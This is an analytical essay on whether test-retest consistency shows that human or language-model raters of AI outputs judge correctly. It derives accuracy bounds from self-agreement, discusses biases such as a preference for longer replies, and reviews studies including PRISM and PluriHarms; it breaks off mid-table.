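Researchers were testing the consistency of professionals long before anyone rated AI chatbots. Ashton (2000) reviewed this work, including only studies in which professionals made judgements reasonably close to those in their ordinary jobs. Most of the studies came from medicine and psychology, weather forecasting, human resources, and business.

Ashton separated studies that repeated a case within one session from those that repeated the whole task days or months later. Average reliability differed between the two designs and among the four areas, so a figure for weather forecasters may not apply to people who grade medical advice. The studies also varied widely in method and quality, and Ashton concluded that knowledge of the subject was "quite meager".

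Wine scores can't be checked against an outcome as weather forecasts can, so they are closer to verdicts on advice or style. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) tested between 65 and 70 expert judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four judges tasted a flight of 30 wines, including three samples poured from the same bottle.

Only about one wine judge in ten kept their scores within a single medal group when rating the same wine repeatedly. Another one in ten sometimes gave the same wine anything from a bronze to a gold. The judges were experts whose scores decided real awards, and they had little time between ratings to change their standards, so experience did not guarantee consistent scores, at least in this field.

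The result sounds worse than it is, because three matching verdicts are harder to produce than two. A judge who chose between only two medals and gave a wine its usual medal 80% of the time would produce three matching verdicts only 52% of the time. The chance of doing so for three different wines is 14%, so a moderately consistent judge can still fail the test. Tasting may also be noisier than reading, because one wine can affect the taste of the next, while a saved chatbot reply is the same on both occasions.

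Hodgson also found that judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than wines they liked. If raters of AI outputs behave the same way, they would repeat their low ratings more reliably than their high ones, and an overall self-agreement figure would not show the difference. An organiser could check by calculating self-agreement separately for items a rater first marked low and items the rater first marked high.

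The largest collection of figures comes from policy capturing, a technique for finding out how people weigh information. A manager might read descriptions of invented job applicants who differ in experience, test scores and references, and rate each one. The researcher uses the ratings to work out how much weight the manager gave each feature. If some applicants appear twice, the researcher can also check whether the manager rates them the same way both times.

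*A Test-Retest Reliability Generalization Meta-Analysis of Judgments Via the Policy-Capturing Technique* (Zhu, Tomassetti and colleagues, 2022) found an average reliability of 0.78. An earlier version, which Zhu, Tomassetti and colleagues presented at a conference in 2019, found an average of 0.79 across 127 studies and 13,913 people, a sample large enough to make sampling error a minor concern.

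Selective reporting is a bigger problem. Only 164 of 955 policy-capturing studies (17%) reported test-retest reliability. Researchers had an obvious reason to omit it when their participants contradicted themselves, so the true average may be lower than the reported one.

Average reliability varied little with 14 of the 16 study design features that Zhu and colleagues examined. The two exceptions were the medium and the type of question. Reliability was higher on paper than on the web, where raters of AI outputs usually work, and higher when people said what they would do than when they reported an attitude or a perception. "Would you send this reply to a customer?" might therefore get steadier answers than "How helpful is this reply?", but this would need to be tested by asking the same raters both questions. The material being rated also differs. A description of a job applicant lists a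 handful of facts, while a page of advice leaves readers to decide what to look at, and their choice may change from one reading to the next.

### Why the percentages can't be ranked

When raters in these studies judged the same items again, the chatbot users changed 32% of their preferences, the annotators changed 26% of their labels, and the similarity raters changed between 21% and 33% of their scores. In the two studies that measured both, raters agreed with themselves more than with each other.

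Two-thirds is a better result for the similarity raters than for the chatbot users, so these similar numbers don't establish a natural rate at which people contradict themselves. The chatbot users only had to pick the same reply again, which they would have done half the time by tossing a coin. The similarity raters had to repeat one of five scores, and random scores would have matched only 20% of the time if raters used all five equally. However, the similarity raters had the easier task in one respect, since they waited minutes instead of three days.

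An imaginary rater shows how much the response format matters on its own. This rater forms an impression of every reply on a fine scale, and the impressions from the two occasions have a correlation of 0.78. (The calculation assumes that they follow a bell curve on each occasion and that the average doesn't change.) The organiser asks for a verdict in one of three forms:

| Verdict requested | Self-agreement | Kappa |
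|---|---|---|
| One of five grades, each used equally often | 45% | 0.32 |
| Better or worse than the typical reply | 78% | 0.57 |
| Flag the worst tenth of replies | 91% | 0.49 |

The rater is equally consistent in all three rows, yet self-agreement doubles from the first to the last. The percentages alone might suggest that people are much better at spotting harmful replies than at grading helpful ones. Kappa also differs between the rows, but puts them in a different order. Weighted kappa would narrow the difference for the five grades, but it wouldn't change the result for two-way verdicts, which have no near misses.

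The choice of items makes the studies even harder to compare. One study selected replies that differed a great deal, which probably made it easier for raters to be consistent. Another selected texts that people disagreed about, which probably made it harder. Testing whether raters are more consistent on summaries than on advice would require giving both to the same people, with the same response options and the same retest interval.

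## Does a stable rater judge correctly?

Suppose an organiser runs a careful retest, with enough repeats to trust the figure, and finds that a rater gave the same verdict nearly every time. The case for certifying that rater would run as follows:

1. A competent rater repeats their verdicts.
2. This rater repeats their verdicts.
3. Therefore, this rater is competent.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Someone who knows the capital of Australia will name the same city every time, but so will someone who is sure it's Sydney. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. The first premise is only about competent raters, and it leaves open how many incompetent raters also repeat themselves.

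How strongly a good retest result suggests that a rater is competent depends on how many incompetent raters also pass. Suppose half of all applicants are competent and 90% of them pass the retest. If 30% of the incompetent applicants also pass, 75% of those who pass are competent. If 80% of the incompetent applicants pass, the figure is 53%, barely above the 50% among all applicants. To find out which case applies, the organiser would need another way to identify incompetent raters, but they used the retest because they didn't have one.

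A weaker argument is still valid. If competent raters repeat their verdicts and this rater doesn't, then this rater isn't competent. But the argument is only as good as its first premise, and nobody repeats every verdict. It is therefore more useful to ask how good a rater can be, given how often they contradict themselves.

### The limit for scores

For scores, the answer comes from classical test theory, which Smits, van der Ark and Conijn (2017), in *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires*, explain for patients' answers to health questionnaires. The same algebra works for one rater scoring many replies. Each score $X$ is the sum of two parts:

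$$X = T + E$$

Here $T$ is the average score that the rater would give the reply over a great many independent retests, and $E$ is the random error on one occasion. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from $T$, and it equals the correlation between the scores from two occasions, $\rho_{XX'}$:

$$\rho_{XX'} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_X^2}$$

Now let $Q$ be the true quality of each reply. Random error has no connection with quality, so any correlation between the scores and $Q$ has to come through $T$:

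$$\rho_{XQ} = \rho_{TQ} \times \frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_X} = \rho_{TQ}\sqrt{\rho_{XX'}}$$

No correlation can exceed 1, so $\rho_{XQ}$ can't exceed $\sqrt{\rho_{XX'}}$. If a rater's reliability is 0.64, their ratings can correlate at most 0.80 with the true quality. This limit is higher than the reliability because a retest correlation compares two sets of ratings that both contain random error, while the true quality contains none. For the average reliability of 0.78 in the policy-capturing studies, the limit is 0.88.

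Test theorists call $T$ the "true score", which is misleading here because $T$ is only the rater's long-run average, which includes the effect of every lasting prejudice. The correlation $\rho_{TQ}$ measures how well that average tracks quality. A retest provides no information about $\rho_{TQ}$, which could be 1, 0 or negative.

A measure's actual correlation with an outside measure can be far below the limit set by its reliability. Smits and colleagues used data from a depression questionnaire with a reliability of 0.93, which would allow a correlation of 0.96 with an outside measure. Its correlation with a clinical diagnosis was 0.40. Part of the shortfall arose because the diagnosis was a yes or no, which a graded score can't match perfectly. The reliability figure also came from comparing answers to different questions within one sitting, not from a retest. But Smits and colleagues cite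 two other questionnaires that predicted outcomes as well as before when researchers shortened them, even though they became less reliable.

The limit applies to a single score. Averaging more and more repeated scores raises the limit towards 1, but the correlation between the average and quality only approaches $\rho_{TQ}$.

### The limits for two-way verdicts

Some items have a right answer that nobody can look up, such as which of two replies is more likely to lead to an apology. When a rater chooses between two verdicts on such items, their self-agreement limits both how high and how low their accuracy can be.

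Let $p_i$ now be the probability that the rater gives the correct verdict on item $i$. As in the model of repeated choice, the expected self-agreement is $a = 1 - 2E[p_i(1-p_i)]$. It is convenient to work with $2p_i - 1$, which is 1 for an item the rater always gets right, −1 for one they always get wrong and 0 for a coin toss. Squaring it gives

$$(2p_i - 1)^2 = 1 - 4p_i(1 - p_i)$$

and the average of this over all items is $2a - 1$. The rater's accuracy, $A$, is the average of the $p_i$. Because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares,

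$$(2A - 1)^2 \le 2a - 1$$

and therefore, for any $a$ of at least 0.5,

$$\frac{1 - \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2} \le A \le \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

| Self-agreement | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 68% | 20% | 80% |
| 82% | 10% | 90% |
| 95% | 3% | 97% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

A rater who gives the same answer on 82% of items when retested could be right anywhere from 10% to 90% of the time. This range widens as self-agreement rises. A rater with 50% self-agreement must be guessing on every item, and so is right half the time. At 100% self-agreement, the rater's accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

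An organiser could justify ignoring the bottom of the range, where the rater is wrong nine times out of ten, by assuming that the rater's chance $p$ of judging an item correctly is at least 0.5 on every item. Their accuracy then can't be lower than their self-agreement, because $p - [p^2 + (1-p)^2] = (2p-1)(1-p)$, which is never negative when $p$ is at least 0.5. Self-agreement of 82% would then mean accuracy between 82% and 90%, which is good enough for many purposes. But certification is supposed to establish most of what this assumes. The assumption fails wherever something makes the rater more likely to choose the wrong answer than the right one, as might happen when they compare a flattering reply with a sound one, and no number of repeat ratings would reveal the failure.

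Neri (2015), in *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching*, used a range of this kind for a different purpose. Observers saw two brief displays and chose the one with a faint target, and they went through some sets of displays twice. Neri used their self-agreement to estimate a range for how well the best possible model could predict their choices, and a simple model of vision performed within that range. A model that predicts a person's choices perfectly also predicts their mistakes, so accurate predictions don't show whether the person was right.

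With more than two labels, the upper limit is simpler. The two verdicts match at least as often as they are both right, so $A^2$ can't exceed $a$, and accuracy can't exceed $\sqrt{a}$. In the textual entailment task of Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, raters chose among three labels and repeated 72.6% of them. If each of those texts had one right answer, the raters' accuracy was at most about 85%. There is no useful lower limit, because a rater can divide their verdicts between two wrong labels and never choose the right one. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves a related upper limit for the average accuracy of several annotators, based on how often they agree with each other. That limit doesn't require known answers either, and it also doesn't rule out that every annotator is wrong.

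All these limits depend on assumptions that Smits and colleagues list for the classical theory: the occasions are independent, the settings are identical and the rater doesn't change in between. A rater who remembers their first verdicts will repeat them more often than if they judged afresh, so the upper limit will still hold but be too high. Drift is more damaging, because it can make the upper limit false. If a rater is right about everything in March and right about 80% of the same items in April, their verdicts match on 80% of items, and the formula gives a maximum accuracy of 89%, even though the rater's accuracy in March was 100%.

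Sampling error makes the limits even less certain. A rater who gives the same answer on 15 of 20 repeated items has an estimated maximum accuracy of 85%, but given the uncertainty in that self-agreement rate, the maximum could be anywhere from about 63% to 94%.

### Steady mistakes

A rater who always prefers the longer reply has a self-agreement of 100%. Swapping the left and right replies doesn't expose this habit, because the rater picks the longer reply on either side. The habit is realistic. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) lists a strong preference for longer responses among the documented biases of automated judges.

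How often a rater who judged only by surface features would be right depends on the items. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well simple predictors could reproduce the labels in five public datasets from surface features of the responses alone. The predictors matched between 55% and 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot conversations that people compared in pairs. A rater who relied only on such features could therefore be mistaken for one who tried to judge quality but did it only moderately well.

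In another dataset, RewardBench, the designers tried to ensure that the better response was never the longer one, to remove the advantage of length. They overcorrected, and the shorter response was the better one in 59.7% of pairs. A rater who always chose the longer response would be right at most about 40% of the time, but would still agree with themselves perfectly.

A rater who gives every reply the middle score also has a self-agreement of 100%. Kappa, the test-retest correlation and the intraclass correlation can reveal this pattern, because they are undefined (zero divided by zero) when the scores don't vary. Some indices of rater quality penalise uniform scoring for this reason, and an organiser can also check the spread of the scores. But uniform middle scores are correct if the replies really are all mediocre.

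The hardest case is a rater who reads carefully and distinguishes good replies from bad ones, but has the wrong idea of what "good" means. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper on whether human feedback reflects real preferences, describes a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative". Other raters might take it to mean "emotionally supportive" or "actionable", and each can apply their own reading consistently for months. When judging replies about the person who made somebody wait out of spite, the rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will consistently favour a reply full of facts about lateness and friendship over one that suggests how to apologise.

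Neither the percentage nor the correlation would reveal a problem, because this rater's scores vary from reply to reply and do so in the same way on both occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks alone can't detect the problem, and suggest asking raters how they interpret the criteria or testing statistically whether the same item works differently for different groups of people. An organiser's simplest option is probably to have raters explain a few of their verdicts before the project begins.

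Consistent mistakes can raise a reliability coefficient. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 check science answers against ten-item checklists. The model got 4.72% of the checks wrong, mostly by accepting points that the answer didn't contain. Zhu calculated a coefficient of internal consistency, which measures how well the ten checks agree about which answers are better. The coefficient was 0.52 for Claude, whose errors clustered in certain questions and answers, and almost the same for the answer key. It averaged 0.47 for a simulated judge that made errors at the same rates but at random.

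A rater's lasting prejudices raise retest reliability just as they raise internal consistency, although the two measure different things. Both coefficients also depend on how much the items vary. In further simulations with the same average error rate, Zhu raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 only by making the answers vary more in quality.

### Machine judges

An automated judge can be stable without being accurate. A program that always picks the longer reply will give the same verdict every time, and so will any other program without a random element, however good or bad its judgments are. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so they can give different verdicts on the same item, but developers can switch this sampling off.

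In *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), three models judged whether summaries were factually consistent with their source articles. Each model judged every summary three times with sampling on. The accuracy figures below compare the models' verdicts with human labels and give equal weight to consistent and inconsistent summaries.

| Judge | Alpha across three runs | Accuracy of one run | Accuracy of majority verdict | Accuracy with sampling off |
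|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Switching sampling off made every judge perfectly stable but did not make any of them more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier describe a loss of accuracy, but the differences are no bigger than the usual variation between runs, so they may not reflect a real loss. Taking a majority of three inconsistent verdicts worked better than using a single fixed verdict, because it cancelled some of the random errors that a fixed verdict would keep.

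The table also contains some evidence in favour of stability. The more consistent a model was with sampling on, the more accurate it was. With only three models, this could be a coincidence, or general ability might improve both consistency and accuracy. Still, it fits the weaker argument that a judge can't be very accurate if it keeps contradicting itself.

Model judges vary widely in stability. On MT-Bench, the same three models had alphas of only 0.27 to 0.56. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reran pairwise comparisons on 29 tasks with two model judges and found that about one verdict in seven changed. On many tasks the verdict was the same in every run, while on a few the verdicts split almost evenly.

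Other model judges are more consistent than people. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data*, Kuzman and Ljubešić (2024) asked GPT-4o and a human annotator to sort 339 news texts into 17 topics, then do it again without seeing their first labels. Krippendorff's alpha between the two rounds was 0.93 for GPT-4o and 0.80 for the human. But GPT-4o agreed with the study's two human annotators no more, on average, than they agreed with each other. Its alpha was 0.69 with one and 0.75 with the other, and the alpha between the two people was 0.73.

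GPT-4o's labels matched the human labels for about 72% of the 1,129 texts in the full test set. Some of the mismatches were probably human mistakes, because all the human labels came from one annotator, who sometimes labeled the same text differently on a second pass. The study therefore can't show whether GPT-4o or the annotator was better at judging news topics, but it does show that a judge can be much more consistent than a person without coming any closer to other people's verdicts.

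*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports a wider gap. Two small, older models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 300 responses three times each on a scale of 0 to 100, and nine people scored the same responses.

| Judge | Same score all three times | Correlation with human average | Average distance from human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 27.7 points |
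| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 18.6 points |

With stability this high, the square-root limit would have allowed correlations close to 1. The more stable judge was also the less accurate one. The difference between the two correlations is well within the margin of error, but the difference in average distance is not. LLaMA-3-8B consistently scored responses too high, by 23 points on average. The human scores are an unusually reliable standard, since the average correlation between two people's scores was 0.967. That may be because all the responses came from a version of GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, whose failures are easy to recognise. Tiwari's result shows that a judge can be very stable and still judge poorly, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens with stronger judges.

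Chen and colleagues tested directly whether model judges can tell harmless edits from ones that make a scientific claim overreach. They made small edits to claims, either changing only the style or making the claim go further beyond its evidence, for example by turning "may improve performance in this basin" into a claim about all basins. Human annotators decided which edits made a claim overreach. The researchers then set the threshold for each of seven model judges so that harmless edits rarely changed its verdict. At that setting, the judges kept the same verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that made a claim overreach. A lower threshold would have caught more overreaching claims but also caused more false alarms.

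The same design would work with human raters. Deleting a warning about a dangerous drug interaction from a piece of medical advice surely makes the advice worse, so a competent rater should give the edited version a lower score. The organiser needs to know only that the edit made the advice worse, which is far easier to establish than how good the advice is.

Some evaluators give stability only the modest role that the valid argument supports. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) proposes testing a judge in two phases. The first checks whether the judge's scores hold up when the wording of its instructions changes and whether their reliability exceeds 0.7. Only judges that pass are then compared with humans. This order is sensible, but the fixed threshold is harder to defend. Zhu objects that low reliability needn't mean the model is a poor judge,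 because the reliability coefficient also falls when the responses are too similar in quality.

Stability is in one respect better evidence in a human rater than in a program, which repeats itself because nothing in it has changed. A person who has forgotten their first verdicts can repeat most of them only by judging on some settled basis, so a good retest rules out careless clicking and pure guesswork. It can't show whether that basis is quality, length or a misreading of the question.

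### When the verdict is the rater's own preference

Stability is much better evidence of correct judgment when the question is which reply the rater would rather receive. In the model of Chew and colleagues, a rater's lasting preference for long replies then counts as part of the right answer instead of as an error.

Suppose the "right" verdict on a pair is the one the rater would give more often than not. By definition, the rater is then at least as likely to be right as wrong on every pair, which is the assumption needed to turn self-agreement into a lower limit on accuracy. The chatbot users in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 68% of their preferences after three days, so a single verdict would have matched their usual preference roughly 68% to 80% of the time.

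A rater who repeats a verdict may still be judging the wrong thing. Asked which reply they would like to receive, they may consistently choose the one that looks more professional or the one they expect the organiser to favour. Ghafouri and colleagues treat stability over time as one of four typical marks of a genuine preference. The other three are that it survives a change in wording, predicts what the person chooses and fits with their related attitudes. If a rater always says they prefer blunt advice but picks the gentle chatbot when they have a problem of their own, their stable verdicts are poor evidence of what they want.

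A genuine preference is also evidence only about the person who has it. A rater may sincerely prefer flattering advice in March and again in April, and a retest would correctly confirm that they like it. A developer still couldn't use those ratings to show that the advice was good, because the rater's stability has no bearing on its quality.

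## Does an unstable verdict show a bad rater?

Competent raters don't always repeat their verdicts, although the argument for rejecting unstable raters assumes they do. Suppose an organiser asks raters to judge 100 pairs of replies twice. In 70 pairs one reply is clearly better, and in the other 30 the replies are equally good, but the form doesn't allow ties. A perfect rater gives the same verdict both times on the 70 clear pairs but can only guess on the other 30, so they repeat about 15 of those verdicts. Their self-agreement is about 85%, while a rater who always picks the longer reply gets 100%.

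So the premise is false for some items, and a changed verdict counts against a rater only if it changed for a bad reason.

### Five reasons for a changed verdict

Given the message from the person who made somebody wait out of spite, a rater might prefer the critical reply on Monday and the encouraging one on Thursday.

A rater's two verdicts on the same pair of replies may differ because the rater was inattentive, for example skimming both replies and clicking the nearest button. This counts against the rater, because at least one of the verdicts wasn't based on a judgement of the replies.

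A rater's verdict may be unstable because they have no opinion. A rater who has never wondered how a chatbot should respond to spite, and doesn't much care, chooses only because the form requires it. Whether this counts against them depends on the question. They have done nothing wrong if they have no opinion on two polite greetings, but someone who has no opinion on which of two replies describes a drug interaction correctly shouldn't be judging medical advice.

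Reversing a verdict doesn't show that a rater is bad if the two replies are a **near tie**. A rater may read both closely and find one clearer and the other kinder, by about the same amount. *Amulet* (2025), which tests language models as judges of long conversations, gives a more extreme example from an existing preference dataset, where annotators had to choose between replies as similar as "You're welcome!" and "My pleasure!".

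The rater may have **formed an opinion on the spot** from whatever stood out. On Monday they noticed the explanation of why spite does harm, and on Thursday the other reply's warm first sentence. They had a reason each time, but no settled view of which feature mattered more. This counts against a rater hired for their expertise, who should know which features matter before seeing the replies, but a rater asked about their own taste has only shown that their preference is weak.

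Finally, the rater may have had a **considered change of mind**. On rereading, they notice that the critical reply gets an important fact about the quarrel wrong. Changing the verdict is then the competent thing to do, and repeating it would have been the mistake. (A lasting change in what the rater counts as good is a separate matter, because it affects many items at once.)

### Missing opinions and weak ones

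Public opinion researchers found long ago that people answer questions they have no views on. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, used surveys that asked the same Americans the same political questions several times. According to the biographical article *Philip Converse*, answers on some issues were so inconsistent over two and four years that people seemed to be responding almost at random. Converse later called such answers "non-attitudes". Ghafouri and colleagues add that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that the pattern of answers changes dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know".

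Political scientists still argue about how much of this instability comes from people having no opinion and how much from error in measuring the opinions they do have. Rating a chatbot's reply is more concrete than giving a view on national policy, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, so raters may have fewer non-attitudes than voters.

Psychologists have a different explanation for changed answers. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, describes the view that people often form their preferences while being asked about them. Much of the evidence comes from preference reversals, in which two methods that should produce the same ranking produce different ones. For instance, a person may choose A over B but give B the higher score when rating them separately. Simon (2008) reports that people are often unsure of their preferences and change them while deciding, and repeats a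 description of preferences as built more than uncovered.

A constructed preference can still contain information. In a **random utility model**, a rater's liking for reply A at a given moment is a fixed part $v_A$ plus a random part, and the rater picks whichever reply they like more at that moment. In the most common version, the probability of choosing A is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_A - v_B)}}$$

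If $v_A$ exceeds $v_B$ by 1.1, the rater chooses A 75% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is a real but weak preference and that developers can defensibly train on it. But even with perfect attention, this rater would give the same verdict on a retest only 62.5% of the time ($0.75^2 + 0.25^2$). The model therefore predicts the pattern among the chatbot users, whose weaker preferences repeated less often.

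Different kinds of rater fit the same model. If $v_A$ equals $v_B$, the rater chooses A half the time. A rater who finds the replies exactly equal would do this, but so would one who has no opinion or one who clicks at random. If the organiser shuffles the order, a rater who always picks the reply in the same position also chooses A half the time, though not by choosing at random.

### Forty-four changed ratings

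Ghafouri and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart using existing data from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. Each participant typed an opening prompt, received replies from up to four models, and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without displaying it. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two replies to every further prompt, and the participant rated both.

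In this dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt. They found 44, with an average gap of 35 points, and sorted them into four categories.

| Category | Cases | Average gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no real preference | 25 (57%) | 36.5 | A standard reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
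| Constructed preference: assembled on the spot | 14 (32%) | 33.1 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact: confusion or careless reading | 4 (9%) | 31.0 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | 1 (2%) | 22.0 | A reply agreeing with a political opinion, scored 63 and 85 |

The search kept only ratings that had changed, so these percentages do not measure how often ratings change. The table would be the same even if PRISM also held a thousand identical replies with steady scores.

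The paper does give a broader figure. Of 683 pairs in which the same person rated two very similar items, 136 (20%) had ratings at least 15 points apart. But this isn't a rate of changed verdicts either, because only 65 of those 136 pairs had identical prompts and identical replies. Another 70 had identical prompts but different replies, and raters are supposed to give different scores to different replies.

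Ghafouri and colleagues used their own judgement to sort the cases. For each one they considered the type of content, the quality of the reply, the pattern of scores, whether several criteria could conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They could think of no plausible preference about greetings and thanks, so they classed all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 with subjective, value-laden or task-based content. This strong association follows largely from how they sorted the cases, though they treat it as evidence that the categories are meaningful.

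A rater could also have a settled opinion that a polite greeting is fine and still move the slider carelessly. One person scored the same accurate answer, about whether people may bury a geocache (a container hidden for others to find), at 89 on one occasion and 15 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues classed this as a non-attitude, but inattention explains it at least as well. They acknowledge that they can't observe what raters were thinking and that other researchers might sort borderline cases differently.

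The 44 cases are also probably not all retests. Ghafouri and colleagues describe them as ratings from different occasions, but PRISM participants regularly saw two replies from one model side by side, and two replies to a simple prompt can easily be identical. Kirk and colleagues say this is how one participant comes to rate the same reply twice, and suggest treating gaps of 5 to 10 points as ties. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), which reanalyses the PRISM ratings, also found 25 opening turns in which two different models, Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1, produced the same text.

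Several of the published examples look like such twins. In one, the participant thanks the model for "very helpful advice", and the reply mentions tips on investing money. A participant is unlikely to have had that exact exchange twice. Four of the nine PRISM examples also include a score of exactly 50, the score an untouched slider would record if it started in the middle. Some raters may therefore have scored one twin and ignored the other, but this is only a guess.

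The greeting's three scores must come from more than one turn, because PRISM never showed more than two replies from the same model at once. "How can I help you today?" is a better reply at the start of a conversation than after several exchanges, so the rater may have been judging different items even though the wording was the same.

### The same request in different words

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated 150 prompts to an AI assistant for potential harm, from 0 to 100. No prompt appeared twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs with similar meanings and judged three of them equivalent. For these pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of the 281 comparisons.

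| What both prompts ask about | Average scores | Raters more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to look for security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| How to override safety systems in a nuclear reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

One person gave one of the two reactor prompts 100 and the other 0. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that raters were responding to the wording and forming their opinions as they went.

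That conclusion depends on the prompts being equivalent, and only one researcher judged that they were. The reactor prompt with the higher average openly proposes ignoring alarms, while the other is about maximising power output. The 15-point difference between the averages suggests that many raters thought the first was worse, and they may have been right. One of the security prompts rules out exploiting the flaws, and the other asks for detailed steps. Small changes like these can matter. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which tests whether language models can stand in for survey participants, left 19 of 108 paraphrased questions out of its main scoring because of wording changes such as "necessary" in place of "should".

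The security prompts are the best evidence of unsteady raters. Their average scores differ by only one point, yet more than a fifth of raters scored them over 30 points apart, so the differences in each direction must have roughly cancelled out. A shared reaction to the wording would have moved the averages apart. Some raters could still have had good but opposite reasons for scoring the prompts differently.

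Ghafouri and colleagues also examined four pairs of prompts in which they judged one to be more harmful than the other. In 7.9% of the 392 comparisons, the rater scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher. One rater gave a score of 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. It's hard to see how weighing considerations would produce those scores. The researchers call them a non-attitude but admit that the rater may have been confused about the scale.

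### Better models or more attentive raters

Ghafouri and colleagues consider several objections, and two of them bear directly on what a changed verdict means.

One objection is that statistical models can already account for the inconsistency by adding terms for individual raters and items. The paper replies that different causes need different remedies. A developer should discard a non-attitude, but a constructed preference may only need a better question. This reply is partly right, because a model can fit the changed verdicts well without explaining them. But a model could include both the chance that a rater answers at random and the effect of a question's wording. Researchers lack the data to tell those two apart, and sorting cases by their content doesn't provide it.

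The paper also argues that the inconsistency isn't ordinary noise, because the less consistent PluriHarms raters judged prompts to be less harmful on average, and removing them changes some majority verdicts. But this analysis defines inconsistency differently, as how much a person's scores varied among different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, compared with random groups of prompts. A rater who wavers would score high on this measure, but so would one who sees real differences between the prompts. The result therefore doesn't show that people who change their verdicts are more lenient.

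The other objection is that raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that the inconsistencies remained among people who had passed attention checks and rated unambiguous items consistently. Li and colleagues had excluded eight people who failed any of three checks, and the remaining raters gave clearly harmful prompts an average of 92 and clearly benign ones an average of 7. But a person whose attention lapses on one prompt in ten would still pass all three checks about three-quarters of the time.

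The Goldman Sachs prompts are better evidence on this question than the attention checks. Suppose that when a rater's attention lapses, their score is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. These prompts normally score about 6, so a lapse on either one would produce a large gap (more than 30 points) 64% of the time. Lapses on about 4% of prompts would then explain all the large gaps on this pair. But on the other two pairs, the same lapse rate would produce large gaps for only about 3 to 4% of raters, and the actual figures were 22% and 24%.

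Random clicking explains little of the PluriHarms result. Careless reading could explain more, because raters may skim a technical prompt about reactors but read a short question about a chief executive's degree. The PRISM cases are weaker evidence about attention, since some may come from sliders that raters never moved.

### Telling the causes apart

A retest can detect inattention without any further questions if the organiser includes some pairs that nobody could find difficult. Suppose a rater answers at random on a share $\lambda$ of items and otherwise always picks the obviously better reply. They then pick the better reply with probability $1 - \lambda/2$, and the model of repeated choice gives their self-agreement on the easy pairs:

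$$a_{easy} = 1 - \lambda + \frac{\lambda^2}{2}$$

A rater who gives the same verdict twice on 90% of easy items is guessing on roughly 10% of them. If the same rater repeats only 60% of verdicts on ordinary items, guessing at that rate can explain at most about 10 of the 40 percentage points of disagreement.

Timing also helps show whether a rater was paying attention. *PANEL* (2026), a platform for human evaluation of AI outputs, flags sessions that finish implausibly fast. It also records how long each participant played an audio clip, which identifies ratings from people who didn't hear all of it. Similarly, a very short time on a page of text is evidence that the rater didn't read it all, though a long time doesn't prove that they were reading.

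Having raters judge the same item more than twice can distinguish a considered change of mind from a near tie. A rater who has changed their mind will usually keep the new verdict (A, A, B, B), while one who finds the replies nearly equal will go back and forth (A, B, A, A). Four verdicts on one item are too few to tell which happened, because random choices can also produce A, A, B, B, but the difference should show across many items.

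An organiser can't tell from repeated verdicts alone whether a rater found two outputs nearly tied, had no opinion, or formed one on the spot. The organiser has to ask the rater something else to find out. *Amulet* calls for a "tie" label in preference data, and *Indecision Modeling* (2020) provides formal models in which a person comparing two options can also answer "undecided". "Equally good" and "no opinion" should be separate answers, because a single neutral button would mix near ties with missing opinions.

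An organiser could also ask how confident the rater is and have them write down a reason each time. An honest rater would probably answer roughly as follows:

| Cause of the changed verdict | Confidence | If "equally good" and "no opinion" are available | Reasons on the two occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Uninformative | Any answer | Missing, or don't fit the replies |
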